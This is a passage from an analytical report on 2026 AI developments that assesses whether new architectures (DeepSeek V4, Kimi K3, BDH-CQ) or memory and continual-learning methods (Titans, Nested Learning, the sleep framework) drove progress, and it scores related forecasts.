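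Memory use also falls. According to the developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, storing one shared vector instead of a separate key and value halves it, and compression reduces it by a further factor of 4 to 128. But the model can read older text only in compressed form, which Raschka calls a clear drawback.

At one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computation per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and 10 percent as much memory for stored keys and values. The saving in computation is much smaller than the table might suggest because V3.2 already used sparse attention, V4's indexer still has to rate 250,000 entries at that length, and every token passes through 49 billion weights, compared with 37 billion in V3.2.

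DeepSeek went further in September with the 40-layer model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Its upper 20 layers take most of their keys and values from the output of the twentieth layer. Most of a prompt can therefore skip the upper half, which nearly halves the computation needed to read it. That matters for agents, which read far more text than they write. Several layers also share one set of stored entries. The main store takes 890 bytes per token, 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model used, so a million tokens would take 0.89 gigabytes instead of 389. Each new token takes only a quarter more computation after a million tokens than after 4,000.

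### Hybrids of linear and full attention

Linear attention replaces the growing store of keys and values with a single table of numbers, W, which stays the same size however long the text is. Kimi K3 uses a version called Kimi Delta Attention. As *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains, each new token with key k and value v changes the table to

WD + β(v − WDk)kᵀ.

D makes the table's old contents fade, at a different rate for each feature. WDk is the value the faded table predicts for the new key, and the difference from v is the prediction error. The layer writes a correction for that error into the table, and β sets how much of it to apply. If every feature faded at the same rate, this would be Gated DeltaNet, an earlier method.

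A table of fixed size can't keep every detail of a long text, so developers add some full-attention layers, which can look up any earlier token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports from K3's configuration file that the model has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of full attention. In 2026, developers most often used full attention in about one layer in four. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). At that ratio, the store that grows with the text is about a quarter of the size it would be with full attention in every layer. The speed advantage of linear attention starts at about 8,000 tokens, according to earlier work cited in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), so short prompts benefit little.

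The best evidence that hybrids don't lose quality comes from Moonshot's 2025 report, *Kimi Linear*. *Kimi Linear* reports that the hybrid outperformed full attention in like-for-like comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning, which is a stronger result than greater efficiency at equal quality. However, the model had only 48 billion weights, compared with K3's 2.8 trillion.

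Developers also borrowed from one another. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, reports that K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps K3's 69 linear layers but replaces its 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention, which limits each token to 2,048 selected positions. GLM-5.3-Flash, from another Chinese developer, combines Kimi's linear layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention and four-stream connections. Other developers changed much less. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) describes a family of models with up to 375 billion weights that keeps the established transformer and adds three small components.

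### Whether the open-weight designs pass the tests

K3 is the strongest candidate for a leading model that adopted a new architecture. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that at release K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and second only to Claude Fable 5 on another. K3 is further behind on Epoch's index, where *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists it at 157.4, slightly below the score GPT-5.4 Pro reached in March. Whether K3 was a frontier model in July depends on how many of the top models the term includes.

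K3 does worse on the size of its gain. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product site, reports that K3's overall scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times K2's, including the gains from better data and training. K2 came out in July 2025, and the best design in use at the end of that year was presumably at least as good. K3's architecture alone must therefore fall short of the threefold threshold by the company's own estimate. The regression by Ho and colleagues gives a 2.7-fold gain per year, so 2.5-fold is also about normal for the year between the two models.

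Raschka describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. K3's most unusual part is attention residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all equally. Raschka traces these to Kimi Linear too. Even if they count as new, they improve results only slightly and add about 4 percent to the cost of training.

DeepSeek's results are harder to judge, because it changed its data and its design together.

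| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Computation per token at 1 million tokens | 100% | 10% | 27% |
| Memory for stored keys and values at that length | 100% | 7% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
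| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The scores are for the models before post-training. V4-Flash, the smaller of the V4 models, beats V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests with about a third as many active weights, though it does worse on some math and code tests.

The published sizes allow a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain. V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain. DeepSeek-V3, from which V3.2 descends, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and took about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If the two models are about equally good, the gain is 1.3-fold. V4.1-Flash took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro. DeepSeek rates these two pretrained models as comparable, which gives a further 2.2-fold gain. Multiplied together, the two gains come to almost 3-fold.

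That is the closest any published design comes to the threshold, but the estimate assumes the whole gain came from architecture. DeepSeek attributes part of both improvements to better data. In Patel and Han's experiments, newer data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain on a log scale, and newer recipes for one-third. If the same split applied here, the new recipes would account for only about a 1.4-fold gain. The estimate also assumes that benchmark scores are a good substitute for pretraining loss.

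Scores on Epoch's index are consistent with this. The July version of V4-Flash scored 154.5, and V4.1-Flash, which has redesigned layers, scored 154.9, a difference too small to be meaningful. V4-Pro's score rose from 149.1 in its first version to 155.3 in the August version. If the August version kept the same architecture, as its name suggests, DeepSeek gained about six points from further training alone. According to the V4.1-Flash report, the model's post-training used no new algorithms, and the important changes were in the data.

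A size test based on pretraining loss may be unfair to these designs. At a million tokens, V4-Pro cuts the computation per token 3.7-fold, which would pass a threefold threshold if the test used long texts. Handling long texts with less computation also reduces the computation needed for reinforcement learning, because models generate long chains of reasoning during that training. DeepSeek argues that its design makes longer tasks and more reasoning feasible, and some of the apparent progress from post-training may depend on it. The design would still not qualify as new, since compressed and sparse attention are both variants of attention.

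One part of V4.1-Flash, a module called Engram, might pass that test. It uses the last two to four tokens to look up stored numbers in very large tables, so the model can retrieve common phrases and facts without computing them. Engram holds 196 billion weights, and the rest of the model holds 552 billion. It is a form of memory inside the network, but it does not learn from use. How much it contributed to the overall gain is unknown.

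The hybrids would pass a looser test. K3 could reasonably count as the kind of fusion that the Manifold market described earlier accepts, so that market could resolve "yes" without contradicting the "no" reached here.

### BDH-CQ and the case for a larger break

In August 2026 the AI company Pathway published BDH-CQ, a model that departs much further from the transformer. It has 150 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the models above. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* explains that BDH-CQ stores information from its input in arrays of fixed size instead of a growing record of tokens. It reasons by repeating the same computation, using each result as the next starting point, and doesn't write out its intermediate steps. Additional repetitions take more time but no more memory.

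Pathway's BDH-CQ solved almost 30 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few colored grids and applies it to a new one. OpenAI's small model GPT 5.6 Luna, on its low setting, scored 34.2 percent but cost much more per puzzle. Two outside researchers reproduced Pathway's result. One of them, Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, said the result showed that architecture, "not just scale," can drive the next leap in reasoning.

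The result is real, but the comparison favors Pathway in several ways. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports training on the benchmark's training set and several collections of similar puzzles, whereas Luna is a general-purpose model. Pathway used the 400 public evaluation puzzles and allowed two attempts at each.

The claimed cost advantage also depends heavily on OpenAI's prices. At $0.040 per puzzle, Luna cost 57 times as much as Pathway's BDH-CQ, which implies about $0.0007 per puzzle for BDH-CQ. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80 percent, and the ratio fell to 11, although neither model had changed. Pathway compared a computed cost for its model with the price OpenAI charges customers, which can include profit and overheads. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much computation each architecture needs.

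BDH-CQ clearly fails the adoption test. The evidence so far can't settle whether it passes the size test, which compares losses at frontier compute, because a score on one type of puzzle can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain. Small specialized models had already done well on these puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which also reasons in loops, had a reported score of about 40 percent in 2025 with 27 million weights. That weakens the case for novelty too, though Pathway's way of storing what the model has read may still be new. Pathway plans to scale the design to 600 billion weights and build a full language model on it. Even at a few billion weights, a comparison with a transformer trained on the same text would be much more informative than another puzzle score.

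### A rumor about former OpenAI staff, and world models

In June 2026 there was a rumor that a group of former OpenAI employees had developed a memory-efficient architecture. The group could be Core Automation, but that is a guess. Its founder, Jerry Tworek, had led work on OpenAI's reasoning models and left the company in January. In April, Core Automation announced that it was working on new learning algorithms and on architectures that would scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. It presented these as aims and had no model or measurement to support them.

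An earlier report, Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026), repeated social media claims that the company's methods might need up to a hundred times less data. It also reported that the company, then a few weeks old, was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion. Investors' interest shows that they thought a new architecture was worth a large investment, but not that anyone had found one. The adoption test excludes rumors, so the claims about data don't affect the verdict.

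World models are harder to classify because most of their developers are not trying to build better language models. Yann LeCun's group at Meta tested his approach in V-JEPA 2 (2025), which trained on more than a million hours of video and learned to predict abstract features of it. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place unfamiliar objects. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates environments that a user can explore for a few minutes.

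Both results are evidence that models can learn useful regularities of the physical world from video, but they don't support the claim that a new architecture drove progress in 2026. They appeared in 2025, and the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models described above use no components from them. V-JEPA 2 is also built from transformer layers, so its main novelty is what it learns to predict, which this report defines as part of the training method.

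| Candidate | Size | Adoption | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Fails: less than 2.5-fold for architecture | Arguable | Fails: known parts, scaled up |
| DeepSeek-V4 and V4.1-Flash | Probably fails: almost 3-fold with data included | Doubtful: well behind the best closed models | Fails, except perhaps Engram |
| BDH-CQ | Not measured | Fails | Possible |
| Core Automation | No results | Fails | Unknown |
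| V-JEPA 2 | Not comparable | Fails | Fails: mainly a new training method |

### What closed laboratories disclose

The most capable models are missing from this table because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their models' architectures. The changes they announce are often ones customers would notice anyway. O'Reilly reports that Claude Opus 4.7 came with a new tokenizer that splits text into more tokens, which amounts to a price increase because Anthropic charges by the token. A tokenizer prepares text before it reaches the network, so this wasn't a change of architecture.

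Amodei has said that every new version of Claude improves the architecture, the data and the training methods. This is evidence that Anthropic's designs keep changing, but he described steady improvement and didn't say how large the improvements were. OpenAI credited pretraining research for GPT-6 Astra without using the word "architecture". That omission is little evidence against a new architecture, because pretraining research could include one.

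Prices and speeds can be misleading evidence of a model's architecture when its developer hasn't disclosed it, as K3 shows. Its linear layers greatly reduce the computation needed to process long texts, yet Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which is not a discount price. An outsider who saw only these prices would have had no reason to suspect an efficient design.

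Open-weight models are a somewhat better guide, because their developers face the same technical problems as closed developers and hire people with similar training. They have all adopted mixture-of-experts and more efficient attention, so closed developers probably use something similar. However, the gap between open and closed models has grown. GPT-5.4 Pro reached K3's level about four months before K3 did, but by November the best closed model was about 17 points ahead of K3 on Epoch's index. Either a secret breakthrough or a much larger compute budget could produce such a gap.

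Silence from companies is stronger evidence against a breakthrough if they would be likely to reveal one. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough in 2026 started at 10 percent, as the historical record suggests. If there was a 30 percent chance that a company with a breakthrough would have revealed it by now, silence lowers the chance that one happened only to about 7 percent. If the chance of disclosure was 80 percent, silence lowers it to about 2 percent. The lower disclosure rate seems more realistic, because rivals could copy a disclosed breakthrough within months.

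The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss brings the chance of a secret architecture back up. Such an architecture would explain why the loss fell suddenly at one company, but so would a return to larger training runs, which fits better with what OpenAI has said. If the fall is twice as likely with a secret architecture as without one, the chance rises from 7 percent to about 13 percent. These inputs are guesses, and the result is close to the historical rate because the two pieces of evidence nearly cancel. Even a chart of OpenAI's loss against training compute wouldn't settle the question, because better data and a better architecture would both lower the curve. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train its old design on its new data and publish the result.

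## Checking what better memory contributed

AI systems remembered more in 2026, but most of the improvement that reached users came from larger context windows and better notes, not from models that learn. Researchers at Google and several universities got small models to store new knowledge in their weights, but no frontier developer has shown that a released model does this in a lasting way. Better memory probably helped agents finish long tasks. It can't explain the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, because pretraining loss measures the model without its notes or search tools.

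### Six ways to remember a correction

Suppose an agent prepares a company's sales reports. At the start of the month, a manager tells it to subtract refunds from the month of the original sale, not the month the customer got the money back. The agent should still do so four weeks later. The instruction is about 40 tokens long. If the agent reads and writes 100,000 tokens on each of 22 working days, the month's record is 2.2 million tokens long.

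| Method | What is kept | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context window | The full text | In the window, until it is full |
| Compaction | A summary of older text | In the window |
| Note file | Selected facts and instructions | On disk, and in the window during each session |
| Retrieval | The full record | In a database, from which a search copies passages |
| LoRA | Patterns learned from examples | In a small set of added weights |
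| Updates in use | Patterns learned as text arrives | In some of the model's own weights |

The simplest method is to leave everything in the context window. A million-token window would hold the correction for ten days. This is expensive because every request includes the whole window. *The million token models* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens, so 50 requests a day with a full window would cost $250, before any discount for text the model has already processed. Meta's small model Muse Ember also has a million-token window but costs $0.10 per million tokens, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026), so the same requests would cost $5. A model can also take more than two minutes to read a full window before it starts to answer. The typical failure is "context rot", in which a model uses text less well as the text gets longer. Models tend to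 neglect the middle of the window most.

Compaction makes room by replacing older text with a summary. Anthropic added an automatic version with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports. Compaction takes little compute, but the agent loses anything the summary leaves out. If the agent compacts its text every 200,000 tokens, it will write 11 summaries in the month. If each summary has a 95 percent chance of keeping the correction, the chance that all 11 keep it is 0.95¹¹, or 57 percent.

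A note file avoids this repeated risk. The agent writes "Refunds count against the month of the original sale" in a file, and the software puts the file in the window at the start of each session. This works well for the refund correction, which is short, explicit and relevant to nearly every report. It works less well when the model has to guess what a later session will need. Notes can also be vague or out of date, and a model can apply them where they don't belong. Space is less of a problem, since an agent that added 1,000 tokens of notes a day would need 500 days to fill half of a million-token window.

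Retrieval keeps the full record in a database. Software typically converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for the current request, and copies the closest passages into the context window. Storage is cheap, and the model reads only a few thousand extra tokens. Retrieval usually fails because the search misses a relevant passage. For example, a request to "prepare the April report" doesn't mention refunds, so the search may not find the correction about refunds even though it is in the database.

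LoRA stores the lesson in weights. It leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has 8,192 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, the adapter has about 262,000 weights, 0.4 percent of W's 67 million. One sentence is too little to train on, so a developer would have to generate many sample reports that follow the rule, and some to which it doesn't apply. After training, the rule takes up no space in the context window. However, it is harder to check or delete than a line in a file, and the developer would have to train a new adapter for each new model.

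The last method changes the model's weights while the model is working. This could let an agent learn both explicit rules and habits that are hard to put into words. It makes the model more expensive to run, because companies save money by processing many users' requests together on the same weights, which is harder when each user has their own. It can also damage what the model already knows.

### Why new training erases old skills

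A model with two weights is enough to show how catastrophic forgetting happens. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 1 after it has learned to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1). It is then trained on a new task, to output 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, this training changes only w₁, from 1 to 3. The model now gets the new task right, but its output for the old one has gone from 2 to 4.

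The model could have solved both tasks exactly with weights of 3 and −1, but training on the new task alone gave it no information about the old one. Large models, with billions of weights and thousands of skills, have the same problem.

IBM sorts the remedies into three groups, and the small model shows what each one does. Replay mixes old examples into the new training, which would lead the model to weights of 3 and −1. It requires more compute and either the old data or a good imitation of it. Regularization penalizes changes to weights that mattered before. If the penalty counts as much as the error on the new task, w₁ stops at 2 and both answers are wrong by 1. The best-known method of this type is DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, from 2017. The third remedy adds capacity. A new weight of 2 that is active only in the new task solves both tasks, but the model keeps growing and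 needs a way to identify the current task.

The brain seems to combine several kinds of memory. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes gradually, more like an artificial network. Google's recent work on memory also combines fast and slow parts.

### Titans and the limits of a fast memory

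Google's Titans adds a small network, the memory, that keeps learning as the model reads. *Titans* (2025) has the memory learn to link keys to values, the same two lists of numbers that attention computes for each token. If M is the memory, its error on token t is

ℓ = ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖²,

the squared distance between the value it predicts and the true one. The memory then changes in two steps:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ

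Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The gradient ∇ℓ, the surprise term, is large when the prediction was far off, and θ sets how much it changes the memory. The momentum term, ηₜSₜ₋₁, carries part of the previous change forward, so a surprising token also affects how the memory is updated for later tokens. The forgetting term, α, shrinks everything stored so far. The model computes θ, η and α from the text, so it can learn when to store something and when to forget. The linear-attention layers in Kimi K3 also correct prediction errors, but they use a single table of numbers instead of a network.

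To see how the terms interact, suppose the memory is a single number that predicts 0 when the right value is 1, so the gradient is −2. With θ at 0.25 and no forgetting, the memory moves up to 0.5. If η is 0.5 and the next tokens cause no surprise, momentum adds 0.25, then 0.125 and so on, and the memory approaches 1.

Even slow forgetting can erase most of a stored memory over a month. If α averages one in a million, only about 11 percent of what the memory stored about refunds remains after 2.2 million tokens, even if nothing overwrites it. To keep half, α would have to average about three in ten million, which means the model would have to set it almost to zero for nearly everything it reads.

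Google tested versions of Titans with 170 million to 760 million weights, and trained the largest on 30 billion tokens. On language and common-sense tests, the two best versions of the largest size averaged 52.5 percent, compared with 48.6 for a transformer and 51.4 for the strongest hybrid. In one test of finding a piece of information hidden in 16,000 tokens of other text, the best version scored 95.2 and three competing recurrent designs scored zero.

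The comparison on hidden information did not include a transformer. *Nested Learning* (2025) tests one, and at 16,000 tokens the transformer beats an attention-free Titans on five of six such tests. In the test with several similar items, the transformer scored 61.4 and Titans 8.2. Titans did better than GPT-4, however, at reasoning over very long documents, with and without fine-tuning for that benchmark. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that missing code and under-specified design choices made the Titans results difficult for outsiders to reproduce.

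The main problem for an agent that has to remember something for a month is that its memory normally lasts only as long as the context. *Nested Learning* classifies this kind of updating as a form of in-context learning, because what the model learns disappears with the context. A company could save each user's memory network and reload it the next day, but it would have to store and run a separate network for every user.

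### Nested Learning's slower memories

Nested Learning proposes updating parts of the model at different speeds so that memories last. In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every token, while the feedforward layers, which hold much of the model's knowledge, never change after training. Google's Hope model replaces each feedforward layer with a chain of blocks. A block with chunk size C adds up its weight corrections over C tokens, then applies them all at once. A fast block might do this every few hundred tokens and a slow one far less often. When new text overwrites the refund rule in a fast block, a slower one may still hold it.

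Hope combines this chain with a version of Titans that also adjusts how it produces its own keys and values. The largest version, with 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 58.0 percent on the common-sense tests, ahead of Titans at 56.8 and a transformer at 53.4. Hope was still worse than the transformer on tasks that require exact recall from a short text, in one case scoring 41.9 against 67.3, which is a serious weakness for an assistant that is supposed to remember what its user said.

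The most relevant experiment tests whether a model can learn two languages in a row. Google gave models material on Manchu and Kalamang, which they had not seen in pretraining, and asked for translations into English. An ordinary model that learned only from its context did reasonably well on each language alone, but its scores collapsed when it had to learn one after the other. A Hope model with three extra levels of memory learned both in sequence and nearly matched the ordinary model's single-language results. This is good evidence that memories that update at different speeds reduce forgetting. However, the ordinary model was not one of the leading models of 2026, which may be better at learning two languages in one context window.

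### The sleep framework

In a model like Hope, even the slow blocks eventually have to change, and then they can forget. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) adds a phase in which the model takes in no new text and works on what it has recently learned.

The first part of this phase moves knowledge from a fast block to a slower one. The software computes the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it. It adds a small low-rank set of weights, similar to a LoRA adapter, to the slower block. It then trains only those new weights, using text the model generates, until the updated model gives nearly the same outputs as the model did before the update. The software then applies the update and clears the temporary weights from the fast block. The slower block's older weights stay frozen, which protects earlier skills. Developers can reserve the extra weights in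 advance and switch them on when needed, so the total capacity is still limited.

In the second part, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, the model writes its own training texts about what it has learned. The software fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each promising text and rewards the texts that improve the copy's performance. Dreaming builds on SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also writes its own training data.

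The experiments used Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. One experiment tested how well a model could answer questions about passages it had studied but could no longer see.

| Method | Correct after studying one passage | Correct after studying 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the passage | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
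| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely helped, which shows why a company can't simply train a model on its users' messages every night. Dreaming accounted for 13 of the 17 points gained on single passages. The sleep framework beat SEAL by only 2 to 3 points, so most of the benefit comes from having a model rehearse in its own words, an idea that predates the framework.

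The model still got more than half of the questions wrong. The benchmark's answers appear in the passages, so it would be hard to do better than keeping the passage in the context window. The test with 200 passages used a single training run rather than separate runs over months.

The framework also helped with skills. A Qwen model with 8 billion weights rose from 73.8 to 79.2 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 76.4 percent for a standard form of reinforcement learning. Without the added weights it still reached 78.2 percent, so the extra capacity mattered little over this short period, though it might matter more after many rounds of learning.

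Another line of work lets models edit their own weights. In a November preprint, researchers at six American universities gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to graded practice problems, with training tools switched off. The best edit raised its score on new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The three smaller models tested either made no edit or broke themselves. The experiment shows that a model can improve its own weights, but continual learning also requires it to keep earlier improvements as it makes new ones.

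### What the long-context tests show

The largest reported improvement in memory during 2026 was in the use of long texts. In the hardest version of MRCR v2, a benchmark of long-context recall, the model must find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent in February, compared with 18.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Buntz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window*, adds that Gemini 3 Pro scored 77 percent at 128,000 tokens but 26.3 percent at a million.

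The jump from 18.5 to 76 overstates a single year's progress, because Sonnet is Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line, but the gain over Gemini 3 Pro is also large. Before 2026, models with a window of a million tokens mostly couldn't make good use of it. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), which launched an independent leaderboard for long texts, also distinguished between accepting a long input and using it well.

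Later scores did not rise steadily. In May, SoylentNews listed GPT-5.5 at 74.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 32.2. If Anthropic's two scores are comparable, its newer flagship scored 44 points lower on long-context recall than its predecessor. Anthropic presumably released it because it was better at other things, so recall can fall while general ability improves. That counts against the idea that longer memory drove most of the year's progress. The start-up Subquadratic reported a higher score, 83, for a model with a 12-million-token window and a form of sparse attention. Its result suggests that models can exceed the limit of about a million tokens at larger companies.

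MRCR v2 is also easier than the refund problem in that the tester tells the model what to look for. In the refund problem, the agent has to realize, while preparing an ordinary report, that someone gave a relevant instruction weeks ago.

BEAM, a 2026 benchmark, comes closer to this. It tests ten memory abilities on conversations of up to 10 million tokens, more than fits in nearly any model's context window. In July, Exabase (2026), which sells a memory system, announced the highest reported scores.

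| Memory system | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exabase M-1 | 76.9% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Hindsight | 73.4% | 73.9% | 64.1% |
| Honcho | 63.0% | 63.1% | 40.6% |

Exabase's score fell only 9 points when the record became 100 times longer. Exabase also used a cheaper model than its competitors did, so its lead probably comes from the way it stores and searches the record. These figures come from a vendor's press release, and the vendor chose what to compare. Even if they are accurate, the best system still got about a third of the test wrong at the greatest length.

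### Switching memory off

Better scores on memory tests don't show how much memory contributed to AI progress as a whole. The most direct way to find out would be to give the same agent the same tasks twice, once with its memory and once without. The closest equivalents are the ablations in Google's papers. Removing dreaming from the sleep framework lowered scores by 13 points on questions about studied passages. Removing the chain of slower blocks from Hope lowered scores by only 0.8 points on common-sense tests, which mostly don't require memory of earlier text. The value of memory therefore depends heavily on the task, and we can't infer much from either result about a frontier agent that already has a large context window and a note file.

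Better memory is most likely to have helped agents on long tasks. An agent that works for many hours can produce more text than its context window holds, and without compaction or notes it would lose track of what it had done. Some of the longest tasks on METR's scale were probably impossible without these methods. If so, external memory was necessary for part of the year's gain, but we don't know how much of the gain came from memory.

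The credit is also hard to divide between models and memory software. Note files and retrieval existed before 2026. If agents made better use of them, one reason may be that the models had become better at deciding what to write down and when to apply it, an ability that comes from pretraining and post-training. To separate the two effects, a company would have to test both old and new models with both old and new memory software. The Shapley average from the second section could then divide the gain, but without those test results any percentage credited to memory would be a guess.

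### Whether good notes would be enough

People who expect external memory to be enough call their view "prosaic" continual learning because it needs no new discovery. They point out that a model's context window already holds far more than a person can keep in mind, and that a model can read documentation in seconds. Companies can train models to write useful notes by rewarding them for notes that help a later session do well. When a new model comes out, it can use the old files and improve them. On this view, an agent with six months of good records behaves much like an employee with six months of experience, even though its weights never changed.

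Dwarkesh Patel argues against this in a June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. His main argument is that some skills have to be learned from small amounts of real experience, much of which is available only after a model's release. AI companies train models by letting thousands of copies attempt the same task in identical simulations. This works for software, but nobody can restart an election campaign or a new company a thousand times. Even buying something on a live website is hard to practice this way because the site will block the bots, and Patel thinks this helps explain why models improved more slowly at using computers than at coding.

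He adds that people learn by compressing their experience, not by keeping an ever-growing store of text, and he thinks the compression helps them generalize. He also considers frozen weights wasteful, since companies use 30 to 50 percent of their compute to run models for users and the models learn nothing from it.

Frozen weights delay learning but don't prevent it, because a company can save what it learns from users and train the next model on it. Patel's argument therefore supports getting lessons into the weights at some point, but not necessarily while the model is in use. A customer's confidential procedures, which are the lessons that most need to be specific to one workplace, are better kept in notes because a shared model shouldn't learn them.

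The argument about practice is harder to answer, because it depends on whether people can write a skill down. A written note can fully convey a rule like "Count refunds against the month of the original sale", but the note "cut paragraphs that drag" won't give a reader a good editor's sense of when a paragraph drags. Google's two-language experiment is the best evidence that changing weights can preserve something that a context alone doesn't, but it measures translation over a short period, not skill at a job.

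A fair test would give an agent a few hundred practice tasks with feedback, clear its context window, and then set new tasks of the same kind. One version of the agent would keep its notes, another would keep updated weights, and a third would keep nothing, with equal spending on the first two. If the version with notes did as well as the version with updated weights on skills that are hard to describe, the prosaic view would be right for most practical purposes. BEAM and MRCR v2 can't settle this because they test recall.

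### What companies have released

By early December 2026, none of the main frontier developers had shown a released model whose weights were lastingly updated through use. The clearest evidence comes from Google, one of the companies most likely to have done this. Google Research's October 27 post *The sleep framework*, which introduces a new method, states that modern language models "remain largely static" once deployed. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of Nested Learning, is one of the post's two authors. Another company could be updating weights in secret, but a model that learned from its users would be a strong selling point, so the lack of announcements is better evidence here than it was for architecture.

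Besides the security and testing problems covered in the first section, developers have a commercial reason to wait. Gabe Goodhart of IBM told the company's news site that customers trust static weights because a model that worked yesterday should work today. A model that learned separately from each user could behave differently for each one.

Start-ups have gone further by choosing an easier version of the problem. Trajectory, founded by former Google and Apple researchers, announced $15 million in funding in May. It adapts open models to each business customer and periodically retrains them on their mistakes, according to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026). One customer, Decagon, makes customer-service assistants. When an assistant has to hand a conversation to a person, that conversation is used to improve the model. Some coding tools already do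 something similar, collecting the changes users make to their code and frequently releasing improved versions.

Retraining this way puts lessons from use into the weights, but the developer decides when to retrain and what to include, and the model customers use stays frozen between versions. Funding and customers show that businesses want such a product, but not that a model can be retrained dozens of times without losing earlier skills, which is the hard part of continual learning.

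### Scoring the memory forecasts

Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Whether he was right depends almost entirely on the definition used. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for the 80 percent probability assumed earlier.

| What counts as continual learning | State in early December 2026 | Score at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
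| Useful memory across sessions, with frozen weights | Achieved | 0.04 |
| Periodic retraining on users' corrections | Partly achieved, in coding tools and some business products | 0.04 if this is enough |
| Lasting weight updates in a released frontier model | Not shown | 0.64 |
| Learning a job as well as a person does | Not achieved | 0.64 |

The definition in the second row has precedent. IBM's *What is Continual Learning?* defines continual learning as training a model on new tasks in sequence while preserving the old ones, and some versions of it use ordinary training in batches. A model can meet this definition without learning during a conversation, but it must keep its earlier skills. The companies that retrain their models have published little evidence that this happens.

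The third row matches the strict sense of continual learning and the claim in the second section. The forecast has not yet come true by that standard, with less than four weeks left. The third row is also the fairest reading of Douglas, because useful notes already existed when the forecast came out, so the problem still unsolved in December 2025 must have been something more. The research did move in the predicted direction. A reader who counts a convincing laboratory method as "satisfying" could point to the sleep framework, though its gains over earlier methods are small and its models had at most 8 billion weights.

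Sam Altman's forecast about memory as a product did better, but it also did not come true as worded. The newsletter *Claude Opus 4.6 pushes the envelope* reports that in February OpenAI released Frontier, a platform for business agents that build up persistent memories and become more useful over time. It went first to a small group of customers. Altman had described this kind of product, but he had also forecast "infinite, perfect memory." Taken literally, that means a leading assistant reliably recalls any conversation or document its user has given it, and the best reported score on long conversations, 68 percent, is well below that.

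The forecast fails if the newspaper's date of 2026 applies to perfect recall, but succeeds if it applies only to major progress toward better memory. Altman's own words carried no date, so nobody can fairly score the quotation itself yet. The more modest forecast, that better notes, summaries and retrieval would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, has held up best. It was also the easiest to get right, because it predicted more of what companies were already doing.

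## Estimating how much research progress investment buys

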